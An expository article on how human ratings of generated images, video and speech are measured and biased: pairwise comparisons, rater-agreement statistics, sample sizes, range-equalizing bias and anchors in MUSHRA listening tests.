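If A beats B 75% of the time, its odds of winning are 3 to 1 and the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

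Such predictions reduce the number of comparisons raters have to make. *Video-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for video generators, defends rating scales by pointing out that comparing N systems in every possible pair takes N(N − 1)/2 evaluations, which is 190 for 20 systems and 17,391 for 187. With a Bradley–Terry model, researchers can leave out many pairs as long as chains of comparisons connect all the systems. But they have to assume that the gaps in strength between systems add up. Raters might prefer A to B for its skin, B to C for its hands and C to A for its background, and no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences. The model also has no finite estimate of strength for a system that wins every comparison.

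Pairwise comparisons rank generators but don't measure their absolute level of realism. The formula uses only the differences between strength scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ten crude generators and ten nearly perfect ones could therefore produce identical results. To learn how the generators compare with reality, researchers have to include real items in the comparisons.

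*TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used paired comparisons to check an automatic measure of texture. Twenty-four people each completed one session of 200 comparisons, 4,800 in all. Each pair showed the same kind of object from two of ten sources: eight image generators and two sets of real photographs. Participants chose the picture with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin or fabric, or declared a tie. The two sets of real photographs clearly ranked highest. The generators each won about half of their comparisons or fewer, and their margins of error overlapped.

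A generator's win rate mostly measures how it compares with other generators, because they make up most of the ten sources. One source's win is another's loss, so the ten win rates must average about 50%, and the high win rates of the two real sets push the generators' average below that. A generator at 48% therefore did about as well as the average source, but its images may still have been easy to tell from photographs.

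The treatment of ties also affects the measured gap between generators. In 102 comparisons between DiT and StyleGAN-XL, people chose DiT 42 times, chose StyleGAN-XL 16 times and declared 44 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, as in Xu and colleagues' main score, DiT's win rate is 63%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.52. Without the ties, the win rate is 72% and the gap is 0.97. Xu and colleagues also describe a consistent preference for SiT-SDE over SoFlow, by 27 choices to 18 with 38 ties, but the evidence for it is weak. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur in almost a quarter of such samples, and the 28 pairs of generators gave many chances for one to appear.

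### Measuring agreement

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree about individual items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two ratings of the same item differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

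Measured agreement depends on what counts as disagreement. Nominal alpha treats any two different ratings as equally far apart, while ordinal alpha treats a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5. In *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), four experts rated from 1 to 5 how well 500 pictures matched their prompts. Ordinal alpha was 0.85 and nominal alpha was 0.59 for the same ratings, because the experts often chose different numbers but usually neighbouring ones.

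Alpha also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.5 between two ratings of the same portrait and 2 between any two ratings in the study. Alpha is then 0.75. If removing the worst portraits lowers the second figure to 0.8 and leaves the first unchanged, alpha drops to 0.38, although the raters are as careful as before. Alpha can therefore fall as generators improve, simply because there are fewer bad pictures for raters to agree on.

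The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(raters) reflects differences in severity, and V(rest) covers everything else, including personal taste and carelessness. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version ignores severity by leaving out V(raters). For Dana and Eli's ratings, the first version gives 0.77 and the second gives 1. The second is appropriate for ranking portraits when everyone rates all of them, because severity then doesn't matter. A picture agency that accepts only portraits rated 4 or higher needs the first, because severity affects which portraits are accepted.

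### Marking faulty regions

Raters can mark the parts of a picture that look wrong instead of rating the whole picture. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They picked 30 prompts of kinds that often lead to visible faults, such as scenes with people or vehicles, and had three generators make a picture for each. Six professional raters with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning then rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.39), and for 62% of the pictures the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

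The same six people also painted over the faulty regions with a digital brush. Each rater's score was the share of the picture's pixels they marked, and alpha for these scores was 0.82. The margins of error don't overlap (0.27 to 0.50 for the ratings, 0.56 to 0.89 for the brush), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Eldesokey and colleagues also found no extreme disagreements with the brush, but their threshold makes this less impressive than it sounds. They call a disagreement extreme if it covers at least 40% of the scoring range, which is about two points on the five-point scale. For the brush, this presumably means 40% of the whole picture, so if one rater left a picture unmarked and another marked a face that fills a third of it, their disagreement wouldn't count as extreme. When Eldesokey and colleagues later used the brush to evaluate four generators, the artifact scores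 ranged from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1, which suggests that raters usually marked well under 1% of a picture. Scores that close together also show that marking can saturate, just as ratings do.

The two formats probably measure different things. A sixth finger can ruin a portrait's realism even though it covers very little of the picture. Skin without pores may cover half the picture, yet a rater might not know where to start painting. Some faults have no location, such as light that is too flattering everywhere, and Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge that marking doesn't fully capture missing objects or missing parts of objects. The marks are more useful to engineers fixing a generator, because they show where it fails. But the rating may better measure whether a picture passes as a photograph, despite the lower agreement. Researchers could test this by comparing how well each score predicts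 whether other people take the pictures for photographs.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded, even when the answer format stays the same. When raters in another experiment by Eldesokey and colleagues used a rating scale to judge whether lettering in a picture matched the prompt, alpha was 0.81, more than twice the figure for realism and artifacts. The table compares these results with those of the two benchmarks.

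| Study | What raters judged | Answer format | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldesokey and colleagues | Realism and absence of artifacts | 1–5 scale | 0.39 |
| Eldesokey and colleagues | Artifacts | Brush marking | 0.82 |
| Eldesokey and colleagues | Lettering | Yes or no | 0.63 |
| Eldesokey and colleagues | Lettering | Rating scale | 0.81 |
| Eldesokey and colleagues | Lettering | Word-by-word marking | 0.89 |
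| Pramanik and colleagues | Match to the prompt | 1–5 scale | 0.85 |
| *Video-Bench* | Nine aspects of video | 1–3 or 1–5 scale | 0.37–0.63 |

Differences between studies are hard to interpret because the items and raters differ too. *Video-Bench*'s raters had a detailed guide, but their alpha for whether the action in a video matched the prompt was only 0.37. *Video-Bench* suggests that some raters give high scores to attractive videos that don't follow the prompt. Pramanik and colleagues' experts agreed much more on a similar question, but they rated still pictures, and the prompts mostly specified colours, shapes, textures, numbers or positions. There is no typical alpha for a five-point scale, and a high one may come from a narrow question or from items that vary widely in quality.

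### Averaging over raters

Even if single raters disagree, their average can be reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

r(k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of seven raters has a reliability of 2.1/2.8 = 0.75. Each additional rater adds less, so reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters. Pramanik and colleagues' experts were much more reliable individually, with an ICC of 0.890 for one expert's rating. The ICC for the average of four was 0.970, which is also what the same formula gives.

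The brush's advantage looks smaller when several people's ratings are averaged. If 0.39 is taken as the reliability of one person's rating, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the average of all six raters, close to the 0.82 for one person with a brush. Averaging can therefore make up for much of the disagreement on a scale, but the area of visible faults would not measure realism however many raters marked it. The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones and make independent errors, so it doesn't apply to raters who discuss each portrait before answering.

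Agreement about one item also differs from the stability of a system's average. In the retest of 187 speech systems, 304 listeners took part and eight rated each set of samples, so one recording's score came from eight ratings and a system's average from 304. That average could be steady even if listeners disagreed about almost every recording. Listeners might also agree perfectly about five recordings that poorly represent the rest of the system's output.

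To estimate the stability of their whole ranking, Xu and colleagues randomly divided the 24 participants into two groups of 12, ranked the sources separately in each group and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 2,000 times with nine sources, leaving out one of the real sets, and the median correlation was 0.917. Since each ranking came from only half the participants, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2, which gave an estimated reliability of 0.957 for the full study. For the eight generators alone, the estimate was 0.937.

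These figures are compatible with the generators' overlapping margins of error, because a rank correlation stays high when only neighbours trade places. With nine sources, the correlation is still 0.95 after three separate pairs of neighbours swap. The study therefore gives good evidence of which sources were near the top and the bottom, but much weaker evidence that any generator beat the one just below it.

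### Raters and items as samples

Adding more raters does not make up for having too few items. Suppose a speech system reads long numbers badly, but none of the ten sentences in a listening test contains one. A thousand listeners would show very precisely how natural those ten sentences sound, but the system's score would still be too high.

If n raters each judge the same m items from a system, the error variance of its average is:

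V(raters)/n + V(items)/m + V(rest)/(nm)

More raters shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone. For illustration, suppose the three variances are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.64. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, is then:

| Raters | Items | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.12 |

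Thirty raters each rating 30 items give a smaller standard error than 1,000 raters each rating 10 items, with less than a tenth of the ratings. A researcher who treated the 10,000 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.01, which is about 15 times too small. When comparing two systems, the error is smaller if the same listeners rate both on the same sentences, because a sentence that is hard for both systems or a listener who rates both harshly doesn't affect the difference. Some error remains because these particular sentences or listeners may favour one system.

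Researchers can account for both sources of error with a model that has crossed random effects. The model includes an adjustment for each rater and each item, and treats both sets of adjustments as random samples from larger populations. The effects are "crossed" because each rater judges many items and many raters judge each item. The resulting margins of error apply to new raters and items as well as those in the study. Researchers can also use generalizability theory, which divides the variance in the same way, to plan a study. They estimate the variances in a small pilot study and then calculate what numbers of raters and items would give the precision they need.

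Xu and colleagues' study used many participants and many pictures. Its 4,800 pairs contained 9,509 different pictures out of a possible 9,600, so almost every picture appeared only once. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, each group had also seen different pictures, so the reliability of 0.957 reflects variation in both participants and pictures. However, the study can't show how far people agree about any particular picture.

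Whether to add raters or items first depends on which vary more. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) examined MUSHRA, a test in which listeners rate several versions of the same sentence side by side on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of listeners and sentences from a large Hindi test and checked how well each sample reproduced the full test's ranking of systems. With fewer than 40 of each, adding listeners helped more than adding sentences. The pattern was similar in Tamil, but smaller samples were enough.

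Each smaller group in this method is part of the full test, so the correlation must approach 1 as the group grows. The correlation shows how quickly a study's results approach its final result, but a study with new sentences could produce a different one. The same limitation applies to Eldesokey and colleagues' finding that rankings from four raters closely match those from all six, because the four are among the six.

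The best-known figure for the number of listeners comes from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge for speech synthesis. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, reanalysed its naturalness ratings and found that the level of significance became stable only with more than 30 listeners. More than 60% of the papers they examined from Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference, based their conclusions on fewer than 20. The number needed depends on how far apart the systems are, so 30 is not a general rule. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. The top systems in Minixhofer and colleagues' test differ by a few hundredths of a point, so 30 listeners would have little chance of ranking them.

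The number of listeners can also be misleading if some do far more work than others. *VIPBench* (2026), a study of whether people can tell that two recordings come from the same speaker, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. The median listener completed 14 trials, while the ten most active supplied 30% of the judgments, an average of more than 3,700 each. If every judgment counts equally, those ten people's habits strongly influence the overall average. The full sample then measures listeners' leanings no more precisely than a sample of about 107 people who each completed the same number of trials.

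## How do the other items in a study change a rating?

The portrait of the woman at the window will probably get a lower rating in a study where the other pictures all come from the best current generators than in one where most of them have melted hands and mismatched eyes, even if the instructions are identical. Nobody has told the raters how realistic a picture must be to deserve a 4, so they work it out partly from the pictures they see.

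### Range-frequency theory

In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain such shifts. According to the theory, people consider how far an item lies between the worst and the best in the set. They also try to use each category on the scale about equally often, so an item's rating depends on how many of the others are worse. The final judgment, J, is a weighted average of its place in the range, R, and its relative rank, F:

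J = wR + (1 − w)F

The two parts have simple formulas, here adapted from Rufus Pollock's *theories of contextual judgement*:

R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

F = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here s is the item's quality, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest qualities in the set, r is the item's rank counted from the worst, and N is the number of items. R, F and J all run from 0 to 1, so a rating on a five-point scale is 1 + 4J. According to Pollock, experiments suggest that w is about 0.5.

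Suppose the portrait has a quality of 70 out of 100. In a mixed set with qualities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, R is 60/80 = 0.75. Three of the other four pictures are worse, so F is also 0.75, and the portrait's rating is 4.0. In a stronger set of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, R is 10/35 = 0.29. Only one of the other four pictures is worse, so F is 1/4 = 0.25, and the rating falls to about 2.1.

| Qualities in the set | R of the portrait | F of the portrait | Rating of the portrait (70) | Rating of the picture at 90 |
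|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The bottom row has the same worst and best pictures as the top row, so R doesn't change. The portrait's rating still drops by a point, because three pictures are now better than it instead of one. If the theory is right, fixing the ends of the range with anchor samples won't completely stabilize the ratings in between.

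Speech researchers usually call these shifts range-equalizing bias. An older review of listening tests compared the scale to a "rubber ruler" that listeners stretch to fit what they hear. The comparison describes the effect of range (R) well but leaves out the effect of rank.

It is less clear whether the other items change what people perceive or only which label they choose. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports experiments in which changing the proportion of blue items changed how people categorised colours. Range-frequency theory predicts this, but so does a rival theory in which people keep adjusting their cut-offs. The researchers then dropped the categories and asked only how similar the colours looked. Those answers also depended on whether one category made up half or 90% of the set. So the other items seem to affect more than the choice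 of label, at least for colours.

### The zoomed-in listening tests

Cooper and Yamagishi measured the effect for synthetic speech in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023). They ranked the 187 systems from the earlier retest by score, then ran four new tests on roughly the best half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth. They reused the original recordings, so a change in a system's score couldn't come from a change in its speech.

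The 200 new listeners were all native English speakers, and each took part in only one test. Every listener rated about 180 recordings, which was two per system in the test of 93 systems and 16 per system in the test of 11.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from the original score | Significant pairs among the top 11 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 |
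| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

In general, ratings fell the most for the systems near the bottom of each new test. The largest drop, 1.28 points, was for a system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge that came last in the test of 11. The largest rise in any test was 0.15, for a professional audiobook reader. The top 11 systems received no 1s in the original test, but many when listeners heard only those 11.

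Some of these drops could reflect a change of listeners, because Cooper and Yamagishi didn't repeat the test of all 187 systems with the new group. But the system that fell by 1.28 points in the narrowest test fell by 0.89 in the test of 23 systems, so it lost another 0.39 between two tests with similar listeners. Selecting the top-rated systems also favours any whose first ratings were high by chance, but this explains little of the drop. With 304 ratings on a five-point scale, the standard error of a system's average can't be much more than 0.11.

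The result is more directly about quality than realism, because listeners rated "overall quality" from very bad to very good. They were told in the instructions that every voice was synthetic, although five of the top 11 "systems" were recordings of people.

### Did listeners keep an absolute standard?

In the narrower tests, most ratings were near the top of the scale, with a tail of low ones. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, because those who had heard no poor systems in the test still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

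But range-frequency theory can predict a skew even if raters use no absolute standard. Five of the 11 systems in the narrowest test were human voices, so nearly half of the recordings were probably close together at the top of the range, and R would be high for all of them. F would only partly push the ratings back towards equal use of the five categories.

The size of the drops is better evidence for an absolute standard. In the theory's simplest form, the worst system in any test has R and F of zero and therefore always gets a 1. The worst system in a narrower test is better, so its rating should fall further. If the 187 systems were evenly spaced in quality, the worst system in the test of 93 would lose 2.0 points and the worst in the test of 11 would lose 3.8. The systems were surely not evenly spaced, but the largest drops stayed close to one point in all four tests instead of growing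 steadily as the tests narrowed. Listeners seem to have shifted only partly towards a scale based on the test alone.

The theory can account for this if people also compare each item with others they remember. If raters of the stronger set of portraits remembered a crude picture with a quality of 10, the theory would predict a rating of 3.2 instead of 2.1 for the portrait with a quality of 70. But nobody can observe which remembered items a rater is using, so this assumption makes the theory harder to test.

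The smaller drops may also occur because raters avoid the ends of a scale, which is called contraction bias. Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ODAQ*, reported it among 26 expert listeners who rated audio from 0 to 100. Some samples were severely damaged, but the lowest average for any sample was 10.6. Contraction bias works against range-equalizing bias, so a system that is clearly the worst in a test may still average well above 1.

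### Finding small differences

The narrower tests also revealed differences between systems that had received similar ratings. In the original test, only two of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly. In the test of 93 systems, 11 pairs did, although each system had fewer than half as many ratings as before. In the two narrowest tests, 25 pairs did. Hearing a wide range of systems had apparently led listeners to give similar ratings to voices they could tell apart.

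The increase from 2 to 25 probably overstates the effect somewhat. The two narrowest tests had more ratings per system than the original. The statistical test also treated all the ratings as independent, even though each listener in the narrowest test rated 16 recordings from every system, so one person's liking for a voice could count 16 times. The test of 23 systems had twice as many listeners, and each rated half as many recordings per system. It also found 25 pairs, so the result doesn't depend on the 24 listeners in the narrowest test. Cooper and Yamagishi also corrected for the number of comparisons. If they counted all the pairs in each test, differences in the original test had to meet a much stricter standard than those in the others.

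Collecting more ratings can still matter more than narrowing the range of systems. The original test found significant differences between 2,400 pairs of the best 93 systems. The new test of those systems found 1,823, probably because it had far fewer ratings.

The order of the top 11 changed as well. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.83 in the test of 93 systems but only 0.31 in the narrowest test. Range-frequency theory doesn't predict this, since a better item always has a higher R and a higher F than a worse one in the same set. Most likely, the original test had barely distinguished these systems, so much of their order was due to chance. The two pairs it did distinguish kept their order.

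### Adding better systems

Ratings should also fall when researchers add better systems to a test. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the naturalness of representative systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four newer systems based on neural networks. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. They kept their order, but Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

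Blizzard tests normally include human speech, so the neural systems probably fell between the old systems and the human voice and didn't extend the top of the range. In range-frequency theory, this lowers F for the old systems and leaves R unchanged. For example, if three old systems have qualities of 30, 40 and 50 and a human voice has a quality of 95, the theory predicts a rating of 2.9 for the best old system and 2.0 for the next. Adding four new systems with qualities from 75 to 90 lowers those ratings to 2.2 and 1.6. The gap between the two old systems shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.6, which makes it harder to detect.

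However, the two Blizzard evaluations were nine years apart. Lechler and Balić (2025) note in *MUSHRA-1S* that the standard for "excellent" changes as listeners hear better systems, so people might have rated the old voices lower in 2022 even without the new ones beside them. The same three researchers later ran four experiments that replicated and extended the 2013 challenge. ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them work, reports in *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* that the presence of both better and worse systems affected scores. Changing expectations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

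The published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system that Google introduced in 2018, show a similar decline. The original paper reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 and described the speech as close to natural. A 2020 study reported 4.20, and a 2022 study reported 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that it is "not at all valid" to compare these tests directly. The studies used different listeners, sentences, training data, configurations, rating increments and vocoders (the components that turn a system's output into sound). Stronger competitors could explain part of the decline, since researchers tend to compare new systems with other recent ones, but we can't tell how much from these three scores.

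### Images and video

Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of speech. No comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how ratings of the same generated images or videos change when the other items in the set change.

The closest test with video used compressed clips rather than generated ones. In *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices*, Storrs, Van Leuven and colleagues (2018) showed people 30 medium-resolution clips on phones in two sessions, alongside low-resolution versions in one session and high-resolution versions in the other. Each session had 22 raters, 20 of whom took part in both.

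The medium-resolution clips were identical in the two sessions, but their ratings on a five-point scale differed significantly, with an effect size of 0.89 (the difference relative to the variation in people's answers). For comparison, the effect size between low and medium resolution was 2.80. The sessions took place on different days, so the other clips may not be the only cause. Ratings depend much less on what else is in the session when people compare each clip with a reference version of the same clip. With this method, the effect size between sessions was only 0.06.

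A typical study of generated images uses only one set, so it can't show how the other images affect a rating. *RAISE* (2025), for example, reports average realness scores of 76.56 for real images and 60.98 for generated ones. With cruder generators in the set, both averages might have been higher. Scores for both kinds of image covered the whole scale. Range-equalizing bias, the tendency of raters to use the whole scale whatever they are shown, could produce that spread with almost any set, so the images themselves may not have covered the whole range of realism.

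Some image studies use a scoring method that makes the results relative even if the raters are not. *LMM4LMM* (2025), which compares 24 image generators, and *MIEScore* (2026), which covers edited images, both subtract each rater's average from that rater's ratings and divide by the standard deviation. They then convert the result, z, to a score out of 100:

score = 100(z + 3) / 6

This removes differences in severity, such as the one between Dana and Eli, but it also makes every rater's average 50. If a rater has a fixed standard and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a picture they rate 4 will score 67 when their average for the set is 3, but 50 when it is 4. If every generator improved by the same amount and the raters noticed, the scores wouldn't change.

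Image collections can differ greatly in quality. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets*, took about 40 images from each of 26 collections that already had quality scores and asked people to rate them all together. Nearly all the images in the LIVE collection turned out to be worse than those in UHD-IQA. The original scores couldn't show this, because different people had rated each collection separately and on different scales.

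The researchers then used the new ratings to convert the original scores of 23 collections to a common scale. They tested the conversion on images they hadn't used to derive it. The converted scores accounted for 92% of the variation in the new ratings for a collection called SPAQ, but only 32% for one called KADID. Rating a sample of items together can therefore make old scores more comparable, though it works better for some studies than others. The common scale also depends on which images were in the new test.

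### Comparing systems

Scores from separate papers don't show which system is better. A generator that scores 3.9 in one paper may be better than one that scores 4.1 in another, because it may have been rated alongside stronger systems. Cooper and colleagues tell authors to include rival systems in their own listening test instead of citing the rivals' published scores.

Even within one test, the gap between two systems' ratings depends on the other systems included. In the portrait example, the picture with a quality of 90 is rated 1.0 higher than the one at 70 in the mixed set and 2.1 higher in the stronger set. Cooper and Yamagishi recommend a narrow range of quality for finding differences between similar systems, but warn that it may make a small difference look large. A significant difference in a narrow test is good evidence that listeners can tell two systems apart, but poor evidence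 that users would care about the difference.

This lets researchers raise their own system's score by including a few crude systems, or widen its lead over the closest rival by leaving them out. Scores and leads can also change unintentionally, because old systems drop out of tests as the technology improves. Readers therefore need to see every system's score, not just the winner's.

Automatic metrics trained on ratings have the same problem. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked teams to predict the results of the zoomed-in tests from the ratings in the original test. A standard predictor trained on the original ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with listeners' scores for the top 46 systems and 0.61 for the top 23. For the top 46, its predictions were typically off by about a point, roughly as much as the largest drops in listeners' ratings. Two teams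 reached correlations of 0.94 for the top 46.

*The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), by one of those two teams, reports that predictions for high-quality speech improved when the training data included ratings from an actual narrow test or a large set of ratings for neural systems only. It also warns that a predictor may underestimate high-quality speech if its developers ignore range-equalizing bias, because a good system can have a low score in the training data just for being the worst in a test of good systems.

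## Do reference and anchor samples steady the scale or shift it?

If ratings depend on the other items in a study, researchers could include the same few items in every study. For example, all studies of generated portraits could include the same excellent photograph and the same crude portrait with misshapen hands. Raters in all the studies would then see the same examples of very good and very bad, and a 4 in one study might mean the same as a 4 in another. Researchers call these fixed items anchors, but they also use the word for two other things.

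### Three kinds of anchor

An anchor sample, like the crude portrait, is an item of known quality that researchers include on purpose. A reference is a real or undistorted sample that they give raters as the standard of comparison.

A verbal anchor is a word attached to a point on the scale, such as "excellent" beside the 5.

In psychology, an anchor is a number or example that pulls later judgments towards itself, whether or not anyone intended it to. This use goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). In one of its experiments, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points,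 about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering whether the answer could be 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high number. A third explanation, scale distortion, is that the anchor only changes how large other numbers seem, so 45 seems smaller after 65.

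Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found a pattern that fits insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. The effect is better established than its cause. According to the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, it remains large after a correction for publication bias, though it seems to be weak or absent for random numbers and for numbers that people happen to see.

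If a high number makes raters look for a picture's strengths, it changes their opinion of the picture. If it only distorts the scale, it changes the number they choose but should leave their pairwise comparisons the same.

Anchor samples also tend to shift ratings in the opposite direction from displayed scores. Seeing a score of 1 would probably lead raters to score a portrait lower, whereas seeing a crude portrait that deserves a 1 would probably lead them to score the other portraits higher, because they look better beside it.

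### How a MUSHRA test works

The best-known test with anchor samples is MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor). Engineers developed it to test codecs, which compress audio for broadcasting and streaming. The ITU standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) defines the test.

Listeners first complete a compulsory training session, in which they hear the full range of faults and practise with the software. Without hearing that range first, they might give the lowest score to a mediocre sample and have no lower score left for a worse one.

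In each trial, listeners can play a recording of about 10 seconds that is labelled as the reference. They also have unlabelled versions of it, each with its own slider. A test of eight codecs has 11 unlabelled versions: one from each codec, a hidden copy of the reference and two anchors. Listeners can switch between all the recordings at any time. If they could compare each codec only with the reference, they might miss a small difference between two codecs that both sound much worse than the reference.

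The sliders run from 0 to 100, with five equal bands labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. Listeners rate "basic audio quality", which the ITU defines to cover every difference a listener can detect between a sample and the reference.

The hidden reference fixes the top of the scale. The instructions tell listeners to give at least one sample 100, because the original is among them. Researchers also use the hidden reference to identify careless listeners, and exclude anyone who rates it below 90 in more than 15% of trials.

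The two anchors are muffled copies of the original, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other without those above 7 kHz. They are meant to steady the lower and middle parts of the scale. But under the instructions, listeners need not rate the worst sample "bad", so the bottom of the scale is less firmly fixed than the top.

### Scores in the middle still move

Anchors steady the ends of the scale better than the middle. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, made two sets of 11 samples by muffling a jazz-rock recording to different degrees. Both sets contained the original, the two standard anchors and three other samples. The remaining five were all better than the 7 kHz anchor in one set and all worse in the other. Each of the 120 listeners heard only one set, and 99 passed the screening.

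The original stayed near the top of the scale and the 3.5 kHz anchor near the bottom. But the 7 kHz anchor, which was meant to steady the scale, scored 27 points lower when rated alongside the better samples than alongside the worse ones, even though the recording was the same.

Range-frequency theory predicts a shift of about this size. The worst and best samples are the same in both sets, so the anchor's place in the range doesn't change. The anchor is better than two of the other 10 samples in the first set and seven in the second, so F rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If w is 0.5, the score should rise by 0.25, or 25 points out of 100.

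Zieliński's listeners had never taken part in a listening test. *Potential Biases in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (Zieliński, Hardisty and colleagues, 2007) found shifts of up to 22% of the scale in earlier experiments with experienced listeners, so experience may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

Both experiments used deliberately lopsided sets, so ordinary changes to a set may distort scores less. *Rethinking MUSHRA* added a stronger system and a second copy of an existing one to a test of Hindi speech, and the scores of the three original systems moved by less than two points.

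Changing the anchor also moves the other scores. Schinkel-Bielefeld found in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener* that listeners shift their scale by up to 60% of the change in the anchor's quality. If the anchor is 10 points better in one test than in another, the scores could differ by as much as six points for that reason alone. Anchors can differ in quality even when researchers make them the same way, because removing high frequencies degrades the sound of a cymbal much more than that of a deep voice.

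### Anchors and synthetic speech

A codec should reproduce a particular recording, but a speech synthesis system only has to read a sentence well, and it may read it differently from the speaker in the reference recording. *Rethinking MUSHRA* is the largest study of how this affects scores. It collected 246,000 ratings in total from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. In the standard version of the test, 113 Hindi and 100 Tamil speakers each rated 100 sentences from three systems: FastSpeech 2, VITS and StyleTTS 2 (ST2).

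The researchers also had 15 listeners per language compare each system directly with the human recording, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better).

| Sample | Hindi, MUSHRA | Tamil, MUSHRA | Hindi, compared with human | Tamil, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.18 | 85.22 | – | – |
| ST2 | 66.74 | 71.38 | −0.11 | +0.24 |
| VITS | 67.65 | 65.66 | −0.10 | −0.57 |
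| FastSpeech 2 | 64.17 | 64.98 | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| Anchor | 70.81 | 20.08 | – | – |

In Tamil, listeners slightly preferred ST2 to the human recording in direct comparisons, but ST2 scored 14 points lower in the MUSHRA test. A smaller study in English found a similar pattern, with ST2 slightly ahead in direct comparisons (+0.21) but 9 points behind in MUSHRA.

The researchers call this reference-matching bias. They argue that listeners reward samples for resembling the labelled reference, so a system loses points for a different but equally natural intonation. However, the ITU's definition of quality counts every audible difference from the reference, so listeners who follow it should penalise a different intonation. A codec engineer would want them to do so, but it is a mistake to report the resulting scores as naturalness.

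The Hindi anchor was a human recording that the researchers degraded by reducing its sampling rate and then raising it again. It kept the speaker's intonation and scored higher than all three systems, so it didn't work as an example of poor speech. For Tamil, the researchers made a much worse anchor from ST2's output by flattening the pitch, slowing the speech, and adding mispronunciations and skipped or repeated words. This anchor scored 20.08, but ST2 still scored far below the human recording.

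They conclude from this that a high-quality anchor unfairly lowers the other scores, that a low-quality one has no effect on them, and that researchers may as well leave anchors out. But they tried each anchor in only one language, so its effect can't be separated from differences between the languages, the listeners and the trained systems. FastSpeech 2 was about equally far behind the human recording in both languages, and it scored 64.17 with the good anchor and 64.98 with the bad one, which suggests that neither anchor affected its score much. A proper test would play the same Hindi samples to two groups of listeners and change only the anchor.

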